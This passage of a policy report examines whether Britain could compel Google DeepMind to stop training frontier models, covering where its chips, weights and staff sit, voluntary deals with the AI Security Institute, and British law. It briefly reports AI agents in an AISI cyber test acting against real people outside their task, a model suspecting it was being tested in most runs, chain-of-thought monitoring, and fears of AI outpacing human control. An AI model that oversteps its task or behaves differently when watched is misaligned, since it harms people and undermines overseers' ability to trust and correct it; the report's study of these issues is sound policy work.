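Google's main British data centre is at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire, just north of London. Google bought the 33-acre site in 2020, announced in January 2024 that it would spend $1 billion on building there, and opened the data centre in September 2025. Google said the site would help meet demand for AI-powered services such as Google Cloud, Search and Maps, so it presented Waltham Cross as a place to run models for customers rather than train new ones. TPUs can do both, but a site of this size would be an odd choice for a leading training run when Google has much larger clusters in America.

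When it opened its Waltham Cross data centre, Google promised to invest £5 billion in Britain over two years, covering buildings, equipment, research and engineering, including Google DeepMind's work. Even if Google spent it all on data centres, that would be about $3.4 billion a year, less than 2% of what Alphabet may spend worldwide in 2026. More investment could follow, as a 2025 planning application for a Google data centre complex in Thurrock, Essex, covered 52 hectares, about four times the area of the Waltham Cross site.

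The English company has almost no compute. Its computer equipment cost £709,000 when new and had a book value of zero at the end of 2024. Electricity use is a better test, because training a large model takes a lot of power. DeepMind reports that the company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of power and heating in 2024, an average of about 0.85 megawatts, which is what one would expect of offices. Epoch estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 drew more than 100 megawatts. The company also paid suppliers only about £15 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Published reports*, far too little to buy a serious training cluster.

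The London researchers almost certainly run their large experiments on machines owned by another Alphabet company and probably located in another country. If Britain shut down every Google data centre on its territory, British users would notice at once, but Gemini's training would probably continue.

### The training data

Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on public web pages and datasets, commercially licensed material, data from users of its products where its terms and their settings allow it, and text generated by other AI models, according to the model card. The card does not give the data's storage location. Training programs have to read data quickly and continuously, so Google very likely keeps working copies close to the training chips.

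People also produce some of the data by writing examples and grading the model's answers. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor, employed about 2,000 people, most of them in the United States, to rate the output of Google's AI products. They work for neither Google DeepMind nor the English company, so a headcount of the laboratory would not include them.

Data is probably the least useful part for a government to control if it wants to stop a model. Much of it is public, it is easy to copy, and Google could collect a good deal of it again from another country.

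### Where the weights are and who can reach them

A chip can run a model only if the weights are in its memory or quickly accessible, so Google must have a full or compressed copy of Gemini's weights wherever it runs the model. The Gemini app alone had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026, according to Pichai and Hassabis, and Google serves them from data centres on several continents.

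In October 2024 Google Cloud announced that British customers could have one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, process their data entirely within the United Kingdom. To do this, Google had to put that model's weights in a British data centre. Flash models are among the smaller and cheaper Gemini models, and the announcement does not show where Google keeps its most capable models.

Some copies of the weights are outside Google's buildings. Since 2025 Google has sold a version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, that can run Gemini on machines at a customer's premises, even without an internet connection. Google protects these weights with hardware encryption, so a customer who has the machine may not be able to read them. Google also gives away the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models, which people had downloaded more than 900 million times by August 2026. No government could recall those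 copies, though the Gemma models are well below the frontier.

Unreleased models matter more to a restraint agreement than released ones. During a training run, Google regularly saves the weights so it can resume after a fault, and it tests the finished model for months before releasing it. The weights are presumably stored in or near the data centres that do the training. Google's model cards describe a model's hardware, software, tests and means of distribution, but not where Google stores the weights.

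Most of what Google has published about access to its model weights is in its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities first published in May 2024. The first version set out increasing levels of protection for weights. At the lower levels, Google would restrict access to its most valuable models and keep models in development separate from those in public use. At a higher level, nobody outside the core research team could access the weights on their own authority unless Google granted an exception. Above that, staff could work with the weights only from computers hardened against attack.

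The 2025 versions instead use a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute, with a recommended level for each dangerous capability. The recommendation for a model able to automate the work of Google's own AI researchers is level four, which should withstand most ordinary operations by the best state hackers.

The framework describes the protection Google thinks a given model would need. It gives much less detail about the protection in place today, and it does not give the number of people with access to the weights or the countries they work in. It is also designed to prevent theft, which is a different problem from government inspection. A company can protect its weights well against theft while keeping them in any country it chooses.

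Whether London staff have access to the newest weights therefore has to be inferred. Researchers who improve a model have to run it, so those who work on Gemini in London must have some access to versions in development. They don't need a copy in London, since they can run the model in a data centre abroad from their desks, and Google may well prevent them from copying the weights. If the weights are held only abroad, British officials could not seize them in London, even though staff there work on them every day.

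Copying the model weights elsewhere would take little time. Google does not disclose the size of its Gemini models, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes. A connection of ten gigabits per second, which is modest for a data centre, would transfer that in under half an hour.

### The service, and the parts compared

Users reach Gemini over the internet, so Google can offer it in a country where it has no machines. Google can also withdraw it from one country while running it in others. In 2023, Google kept Bard, as its chatbot was then called, out of the European Union for several months while regulators raised privacy questions, although it was already available in Britain.

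The table shows where each part is likely to be in December 2026. The times in the last column are rough estimates of how long a move would take in practice, leaving aside any laws that might forbid it.

| Part | Where it is | How sure | How fast it could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's leaders | Mostly California | High | Several have already moved |
| Researchers and engineers | Over half in North America; perhaps a fifth to a quarter in London | Medium for the total, low for those on Gemini | Months for one person; a year or more for a large team, and many might refuse |
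| Training chips | Probably the United States | Medium; Google does not name the sites | Weeks to ship, if a building with enough power is ready |
| Data centres | Mostly the United States; one main site in Britain | High | Not movable; Waltham Cross took about 20 months from announcement to opening |
| Training data | Probably near the training chips | Low | Days or weeks |
| Weights of unreleased models | Probably the United States | Low to medium | Under an hour |
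| Weights of released models | Several countries, including Britain for at least one smaller model | High that there are many copies; low for any one model | Already spread |
| Service to users | Worldwide | High | Google could cut off a country within days |

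## What Britain has obtained from the laboratory by voluntary agreement

Most of what a British inspector would want to see at Google DeepMind is probably abroad, so British governments have relied on asking for it. Since 2023 Google has let AISI test its models, signed safety promises at a summit that Britain co-hosted, and agreed a memorandum with a British minister. None of these arrangements is legally binding, so Google's record of keeping them is some guide to how far it would comply with another British request or an international declaration without legal force.

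### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held an AI summit in Seoul, six months after Britain hosted the first one at Bletchley Park. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The British government's list of signatories includes Google but not Google DeepMind or the English company.

Google promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and publish all this as a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under paragraph VII, the second to last, a company reports publicly on how it is carrying out its promises, but may withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details. Under paragraph VIII, it explains how outsiders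 such as governments take part in assessing its models, if they do.

The strongest commitment is that a company will, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below its thresholds. This is probably the closest Google has come to telling a British government that it would stop. But Google chooses the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

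Under the text, a company should also take advice on its thresholds, as appropriate, from its "home government", which a footnote defines as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. The thresholds should be consistent with international agreements that government has joined. Google's home government is the American one. If Britain joined a restraint agreement and the United States did not, Google could leave its thresholds unchanged without breaking anything it agreed to in Seoul. If DeepMind had won its independence and signed as a London company, its home government would have been the British one.

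Google easily met the deadline for a safety framework because it had published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit. This is weak evidence of British influence, since Google had already written the document when it promised to produce one. The promises about openness are a better test, because keeping them could delay a product launch or make it embarrassing for Google.

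### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, though it advertised a clear lead over competing models on industry benchmarks. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and a longer report in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). One AI governance expert called the six-page card "meager" and "worrisome".

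In an open letter on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its word. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, organised the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). It now has 63 signatories, including MPs, peers, bishops and many members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treat such commitments as optional.

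The parliamentarians argued that Google had released the model without the openness that paragraph VIII requires. They wrote that the card lacked any real detail about outside evaluation and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether AISI had tested the model. They also anticipated the defence that the March version was only "experimental", arguing that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever its label. They asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say for each model which agencies and outside firms tested it and when.

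Google answered the same day. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo safety checks by AISI and other outside testers. So the letter, or the press attention around it, did prompt an answer to the question about AISI. But the statement Nolan quoted gave no dates, so outsiders could not tell whether AISI had tested the model before the public started using it.

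Google's defence is better on the wording of the commitments than its critics allowed. The Seoul text requires a company to assess a model before deploying it, but sets no deadline for publishing the results. It also does not define deployment, which is presumably why the parliamentarians asked Google to do so. The parliamentarians have the stronger case on the purpose of the commitments, because a safety report is much less useful to a government if it arrives after the public has been using the model for weeks. Critics also pointed to promises Google made in 2023 to the White House and in an international code of conduct.

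The commitments named no body that could rule on the complaint and carried no penalty. Other companies also tested their limits. Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

Google has since published more, and sooner. It released a model card for Gemini 3 Pro at the model's launch in November 2025 and said it had given AISI early access. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a model from October 2026, is more than 90 pages long. It has separate sections on independent external testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, and a long assessment of the risk of losing control of the model.

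It is doubtful how much credit Britain can take for this improvement. In the summer of 2025 Google also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits signatories to give European regulators a safety and security report on their most capable models. The code is voluntary, but following it is a way to comply with a law that carries fines. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety summary with each new frontier model and to state how far outside evaluators took part. Both cover much of what the British parliamentarians had requested. Their letter may have helped, but Google had legal reasons to change its practice anyway.

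### The memorandum of December 2025

Britain's most specific agreement with the laboratory is a memorandum of understanding that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, published on 11 December 2025. Liz Kendall, then the Secretary of State, signed for the government, and Hassabis signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind.

The contracting party on Hassabis's side, however, is an American company. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) defines "Google DeepMind" as Google LLC, of 1600 Amphitheatre Parkway, Mountain View. DeepMind Technologies Limited is not a party. Choosing Google LLC made sense if the government wanted access to Gemini, but it means that Britain's main written understanding covering its best-known AI laboratory is with a company in California.

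The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, so it should expire around December 2028. It is voluntary and not legally binding, and much of it is loosely worded. It creates no financial commitments and leaves both sides free to make binding agreements later.

| What Google offers | What the wording leaves to Google |
|---|---|
| "Priority technical access" to its frontier models for AISI | Which models, how long before release, and on what terms |
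| More exchange of technical information, including signs that AI progress is accelerating | Which internal figures to share |
| Priority access for British scientists to research tools such as AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts weather | How long the priority lasts, and over whom |
| Help for public services, including a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum | Nearly everything: Google "may offer" engineers and "will explore" a package for government departments |

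The first two rows matter most for a restraint agreement, because officials need to test a developer's models and see how fast its research is moving to know whether it is near a dangerous threshold. The memorandum offers some of both, but it doesn't entitle AISI to a copy of the weights, advance notice of a training run or a say in whether Google releases a model. If Google declined to hand over a model, DSIT could complain or make the refusal public, but it could not sue under the memorandum.

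A second, narrower memorandum covers research. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote for Google DeepMind that the company had tested its most capable models with AISI since November 2023 and would now share proprietary models, data and ideas for joint studies. The subjects of these studies include AI's effect on the economy and the monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, which can reveal an intention not apparent in the answer. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* similarly describes the arrangement as two-way access to data and ideas.

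The arrangement lets AISI examine models in more depth than an ordinary customer can and work directly with people who build them. Google benefits too, because AISI's testers may find faults before criminals do and a government's involvement reassures customers. Both sides gain, which is probably why the arrangement has lasted for three years without a law requiring it. It would help Britain much less if its interests and Google's diverged, as they would most clearly over a ban on frontier AI.

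Even if every laboratory cooperates fully, AISI's own problems can prevent it from running the riskiest tests. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, well outside their task. It stopped its most dangerous cyber evaluations while it tightened controls on internet access and set up real-time monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume.

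### An American request and British testing

Voluntary access can easily stop. In September 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

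*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Politico report, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said it was made partly "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The Americans wanted to secure their own systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic appeared to have complied.

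Within weeks, Britain got its access back, or at least American permission for it. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) carried a report on 12 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Britain had any legal means to force the change.

Neither account names Google as a recipient of the request, and Google may have kept working with AISI throughout. But the official's reason applies as much to Google LLC as to Anthropic. The memorandum would have given AISI little protection because it is non-binding, so Google could have held back a model without breaching a contract. Google could also have put American testers first without breaking the Seoul commitments, which list home governments among the suitable evaluators and do not name AISI.

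Sixty British parliamentarians obtained a statement from Google in the Gemini 2.5 dispute, whereas in this case one American office apparently persuaded a leading laboratory to change whom it shared its models with. The comparison suggests that the United States has more influence, as one would expect from where the companies have their headquarters. It is weak evidence, though, because the cases involve different companies and different requests, and the British letter came from backbenchers rather than the government.

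### AISI's letter and the Manchester Compact

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up the work. The government published their letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, AI systems would build more capable successors without human involvement. The directors believe that AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, though they say they are highly uncertain.

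The letter relies partly on figures from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports two of them: AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, and OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. AISI added its own results. In 85% of its test runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to trust.

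Google had reached a calmer conclusion about its own work a month earlier. The Argon report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although Google was automating some parts of it with humans still involved. This does not contradict the letter, since AISI was describing the industry as a whole and the laboratories may be at different stages. But a government deciding how worried to be about Google DeepMind would want the figures behind Google's finding. Google has promised to exchange information on this subject under the memorandum, but it decides how much to hand over.

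Burnham took the warning to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, on 30 November. He had already said in September that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI, as Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported. Now he proposed four guardrails for the G20 deal he wants in 2027, which he calls the Manchester Compact:

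1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. **AI for good.** Developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

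The third could change the most at Google DeepMind. The Prime Minister suggested that the experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). An expert based at King's Cross could talk to researchers every day and would learn far more than from a finished model card. To check a training run, though, the expert would also need access to records and machines that Google probably keeps in the United States, which would require the cooperation of either Google or the US government.

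Burnham is still asking the companies to be transparent and responsible, and has offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, which Faisal dates to 14 and 15 December. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham has admitted that the world cannot wait that long to act, The Straits Times reports. Even a successful summit may not produce binding law, since G20 leaders usually issue declarations rather than treaties.

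Britain can pursue frontier AI under all four guardrails, because they are conditions on how developers work. If that work stopped, there would be little to report or verify under the second and third. Burnham told the committee that AI should bring large gains in health and productivity, and he has created a cabinet committee, which he will chair, to pursue those opportunities and manage the risks. The latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier models.

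A strict reading of the first guardrail, under which humans must always be able to notice a fault and intervene, could still forbid a laboratory from letting AI systems design and train their successors unsupervised. That would limit one kind of frontier research, perhaps the fastest kind. But the limit would apply to developers in every country that joined, and would not require Britain to give up work that others continued.

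### Hassabis on a pause

Burnham spoke to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 28 November, two days before he announced the guardrails. Hassabis publicly backed Burnham on 1 December. Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026), a Chinese report on his post on X, reports that he called human oversight and evolving safety and security standards essential as AI development speeds up, and that he looked forward to working with governments on the right balance. In Sina's account, he did not mention the Manchester Compact or a pause.

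The endorsement required little of Hassabis, since Google already says it tests its models and keeps humans involved in its research. He also gave up daily control of Gemini in August, so his support is not an instruction to the people who train it. The endorsement still helps Burnham, who can tell other governments that a leading figure in the industry accepts the general idea.

Hassabis had gone further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said he would advocate a pause in AI development if other companies and countries would do the same, according to *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* by Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister. Hunt wants Britain to lead negotiations for such a pause, and saw no sign that the companies could or would arrange one themselves.

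Hassabis's condition is reasonable on its own terms, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors and may not make the world any safer. But a British pledge to forgo frontier AI, combined with an American exemption, would not meet that condition, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's own staff in California could carry on. Someone who supports a universal pause could consistently oppose a ban that stopped only the London office.

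He was also speaking about what he himself would advocate, and nothing in Hunt's account shows that this was Alphabet's policy. Pichai and Alphabet's board would have to decide whether the group paused. In the meantime Google has been advertising its speed. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its boast in October about "the pace at which we’re pushing the frontier forward". This shows that Alphabet was not holding back on its own while it waited for others to join, but it doesn't prove that Alphabet would refuse a general pause, since nobody has yet offered it one.

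## What British law can compel from the laboratory

If Alphabet refused a British request to stop training Gemini, ministers could not order it to stop, because Parliament has not passed a law giving them that power. Existing laws do give ministers or regulators some control over other parts of the laboratory's business, such as who owns it, what technology leaves the country and whose personal data goes into a model. Four of these laws come closest to a power over training.

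| Law | What triggers it | What the authorities can order | Maximum penalty | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Someone gains control of a company or asset, and ministers suspect a risk to national security | Block the deal, undo it or attach conditions | Five years in prison; a fine of £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Training a model is not a deal |
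| Export Control Act 2002 and the orders under it | Listed technology, or technology for certain weapons and military uses, is about to leave Britain | Refuse a licence | Ten years in prison and an unlimited fine | Training abroad can carry on |
| Data protection law | A company breaks the rules on personal data | Stop using the data | A fine of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The company can train on other data |
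| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security | Temporary regulations that can ban activities and take property | Three months in prison and a fine | The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them, and are hard to enforce abroad |

Parliament had other problems in mind when it passed all four, so how far each would stretch to an AI laboratory is partly guesswork.

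### Deals, reorganisations and intellectual property

The National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, lets ministers review deals only as far back as 12 November 2020, the day after the government introduced the bill. They therefore cannot review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind or the 2019 reorganisation, which put a new holding company above the English one. The 2023 merger with Google Brain is recent enough, but ministers have only six months to act once they learn of a deal, and Google announced that merger publicly.

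For new deals, the Act requires a buyer to notify the government before taking more than a quarter of the shares or votes in a company that works in one of 17 sensitive sectors. A purchase without approval has no legal effect. Ministers can also call in a deal for review in any other part of the economy if they suspect a risk to national security.

AI is one of the 17 sectors, but the 2021 regulations define it quite narrowly. They cover companies working on AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security, and do not list building a general-purpose model. DeepMind does research on robots and on finding software flaws, so a buyer of the English company would very probably still have to notify. The government consulted in 2025 on changing the sectors, but the definition affects a buyer's duty to notify much more than it affects ministers'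 power to intervene.

Alphabet could trigger the Act without selling anything to an outsider. If it placed a new American company directly above DeepMind Technologies Limited, that company would gain control of the English one, and the law treats this as an acquisition even though Alphabet would own both. The government said in July 2025 that it planned to exempt some internal reorganisations from compulsory notification. Even with that exemption, the government could still call in a reorganisation for review.

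Moving intellectual property out of the English company could also count. The Act covers "qualifying assets", which include source code, algorithms, trade secrets and other valuable information, if they are used in connection with activities in Britain. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, or to direct its use, to a greater extent than before. In July 2022, ministers blocked a deal under the Act for the first time, stopping the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, even though no shares would have changed hands.

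Unlike the Chinese company, Google may already have all the rights it needs. If the English company owned a training method that nobody else in the group could use, transferring it to Google LLC would be a trigger. But if, as the accounts suggest, the group companies paying for the research already own the results, Google LLC would have nothing left to acquire.

Projects are even easier to move. If Kavukcuoglu transferred part of the work on Gemini from a team at King's Cross to one in Mountain View, nobody would have acquired a company, and employees are not assets under the Act. Ministers might argue that the Mountain View team had gained British know-how, but they would have to identify information that Google LLC could not use before. They might also learn of the change too late, because buyers of assets have no duty to notify them. An order to return a computer file would not remove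 the knowledge of people who had already read it.

If a transfer did trigger the Act, ministers could freeze the deal while they examined it, then block it, impose conditions or appoint someone to supervise. An order can govern conduct abroad by a British company or by anyone who carries on business in Britain, which probably includes Google LLC. A fine of 5% of turnover would be about £66 million for the English company alone, based on its 2024 revenue, and more than $20 billion for Alphabet.

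However, an order must be necessary and proportionate to the risk that the deal creates. A transfer of patents to California might justify an order to keep a working copy of the research in London, but hardly an order to stop training Gemini. The Act is also poorly suited to a government that has pledged to forgo frontier AI. Ministers use it to keep sensitive work with owners they trust, often British ones, but under a pledge they would want frontier work in London to end and might welcome its move abroad.

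### Technology leaving the country

Export controls cover technology as well as goods. A company needs a licence to export anything on the UK Strategic Export Control Lists, and sending technology abroad by email or upload counts as an export. For most of the lists, "technology" means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item.

Britain's export control lists cover some powerful computers, encryption products and, since 2024, certain quantum and semiconductor technology. No entry appears to name model weights or the know-how for training a general-purpose model. A version of Gemini that Google adapted specially for a weapon might fall under the military entries. Catch-all rules also cover unlisted technology if the exporter knows, or the government tells it, that the technology is for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an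 arms embargo. The United States is not under embargo, so the military-use rule would not apply even if the Pentagon were the customer.

Ministers could add model weights to the export control lists by order, without a new Act. The order would need to serve one of the purposes in the Export Control Act 2002, such as protecting national security, or it would expire within a year. The Act's section on academic freedom also stops ministers from restricting ordinary scientific communication more than necessary. Ministers would also have to exclude the weights from the general licence that lets companies send most listed dual-use items to the United States without applying case by case. A determined government could do all of this without difficulty.

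But the export control would probably cover very little, because the weights of Google's unreleased models are probably already in the United States. A researcher working on them from London would not be exporting them from Britain, since the files would be stored abroad.

A control on training know-how would have more effect. If ministers added frontier training methods to the export control list, a London engineer would need a licence to send new code to colleagues in California or advise them on a training run. By refusing every application, ministers could stop the London office from contributing to Gemini. The training run would continue, but Google would lose the help of some very good people unless they moved abroad. The control would also not cover a model that Google trained and kept in Britain, because nothing would leave the country.

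### Personal data and emergencies

Data protection law comes closest to regulating training itself, because the training data for a model like Gemini includes personal information. The regulator can order a company to stop processing that information unlawfully. The law applies to the activities of a company's British offices even if the computers are abroad, and it can apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain.

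Britain's data protection regulator has already intervened in DeepMind's work and in AI training. In 2017 the Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. Her ruling applied only to the trust, which had to change its practice, and DeepMind kept working with it. In June 2024 Meta paused plans to train AI on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the regulator raised concerns. It resumed them three months later with a simpler way for users to object.

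The Meta case suggests that Google would remove the disputed data, change its notices to users or wait for the regulator to be satisfied, and then train as before. A regulator that used privacy law to stop a model for being too capable would probably lose in court.

The Civil Contingencies Act is broader but far harder to invoke. The emergency must be happening or about to happen, the need must be urgent, and ordinary law must be inadequate. Parliament must then approve any emergency regulations within seven days. Ministers did not use this power even in the Covid-19 pandemic. A dangerous AI system spreading through British networks might qualify as an emergency, but a foreign company's plan to train a better model months from now probably would not.

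In September, some peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). On 30 November, Burnham confirmed that attackers using AI tools had hit the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). The government took services offline and ordered reviews of its defences. A power to shut down an AI system could help in such an attack if the system ran in Britain, but it would not stop a company from training another one elsewhere.

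### What is before Parliament

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election, which it won, proposed "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, found that the government had introduced no such legislation by mid-October 2026. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 does let ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it by then. Ministers would take a large legal risk if they used a power of that kind to ban training.

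In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the existing law patchy and confused, and criticised it for not targeting the people who create AI systems. Developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their products.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. Ministers have no statutory power, for example, to obtain a model for testing or to restrict or halt its deployment. Another gap is that companies face too few controls before release on training, internal use and containing a model that misbehaves. The committee wants targeted laws and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside an international convention.

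The report also describes most of the leading developers as based in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". That is fair for most of them, but it understates the UK's reach over Google DeepMind, which has an English company and more than a thousand people in London. A Google DeepMind representative also gave evidence to the committee in person on 13 October, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Parliament could therefore impose a duty to prevent harm on the company. Whether that duty covered a model that Google trained in Iowa would depend on how Parliament worded it.

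Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, raised the report with Burnham on 30 November and asked whether the laboratories would accept his four guardrails. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham replied that he had gathered from some people there that intervention was needed.

The nearest thing to a frontier AI law before Parliament this autumn was a government amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. On 12 October the AI minister told MPs that the government was considering how the bill, then in the House of Lords, could also cover the risk of losing control of AI (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government tabled the amendment a week later.

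Accounts of that amendment differ in emphasis. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and impose sanctions if they refuse. Smith is arguing against the clause in an opinion piece, so she has reason to give it the widest reading. But the two accounts are compatible, since an official who wants to understand an incident may need to inspect the developer.

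Even on Smith's reading, the clause covers checking models but not stopping their development. She explains that a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company used its model. Google might well qualify because it already sells Gemini models. A model still in training has no customers, though, so ministers would struggle to show that an essential service depended on it. The sanctions would punish a company for refusing an inspection, but one that let the inspectors in could go on training.

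An earlier set of amendments would give ministers more leverage over Google's sales. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reported in August that the amendments would let a senior minister order firms in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable and remove what they had already installed. The public notice would not have to name the supplier. Ministers could use this power to make British hospitals and power companies stop using Gemini on national security grounds. Google would lose some revenue, but the hospitals and power companies would also lose the service.

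Peers also debated an AI regulation bill from outside government on 4 June. One speaker blamed "wait and see" for action that was partial, piecemeal and voluntary, according to Parallel Parliament's record (2026). A bill like this seldom becomes law without the government's support, which this one lacks. Ministers want an international agreement before any dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

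On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, gave the BBC a further reason for waiting, arguing that Britain might lose access to the best models if it legislated alone, which would be counterproductive. He said this was not something "any one country could pass a law for" (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). The law he rejected would have required independent testing (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026), a far milder measure than a ban.

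His worry is reasonable, since Google can withdraw a service from a country within days. The evidence on how much regulation delays models is less clear. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. She blames regulatory friction. But Britain has no frontier AI law, so its 7% must come from other laws or from commercial choices. The EU does have one, and its figure is four percentage points higher. A British ban on development would be a much bigger provocation than a testing rule, and these figures don't show how Google would respond to it.

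### How fast Parliament can act

Reynolds has shown how quickly Britain can legislate alone. In April 2025, when he held the same post, British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was about to let the company's two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe run out of raw materials. They were the last in Britain that made steel from iron ore. Jingye said the works was losing about £700,000 a day. If a blast furnace goes cold, the molten iron sets inside and may ruin it, so the government had only days to act.

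Ministers recalled Parliament from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April, and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act passed both Houses and received royal assent that day. It lets a minister direct how a steel company uses its equipment if the equipment is at risk of falling idle and the public interest requires that it keep working. If the company disobeys, officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and run the equipment themselves. Anyone who disobeys a direction without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison.

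It achieved its immediate purpose, because officials found coal and iron ore and the furnaces stayed alight. Jingye still owned the company, and the government paid hundreds of millions of pounds over the following year to keep the works going.

The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 applies only to steel, but Parliament could pass a similar law for AI, also in one day. That law could forbid anyone in Britain to work on a training run above a set size, order the English company to stop, and send inspectors to its King's Cross offices. Parliament would not have to wait for a treaty, though a statute implementing one would raise further questions. The main obstacle is that this government does not want such a law.

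### What happened at Nexperia

The Netherlands tried something similar with the chipmaker Nexperia later that year, and the result was much messier. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. In November 2022, British ministers had already used the National Security and Investment Act to make Nexperia sell at least 86% of a chip plant in Newport, Wales, that it had taken over the year before.

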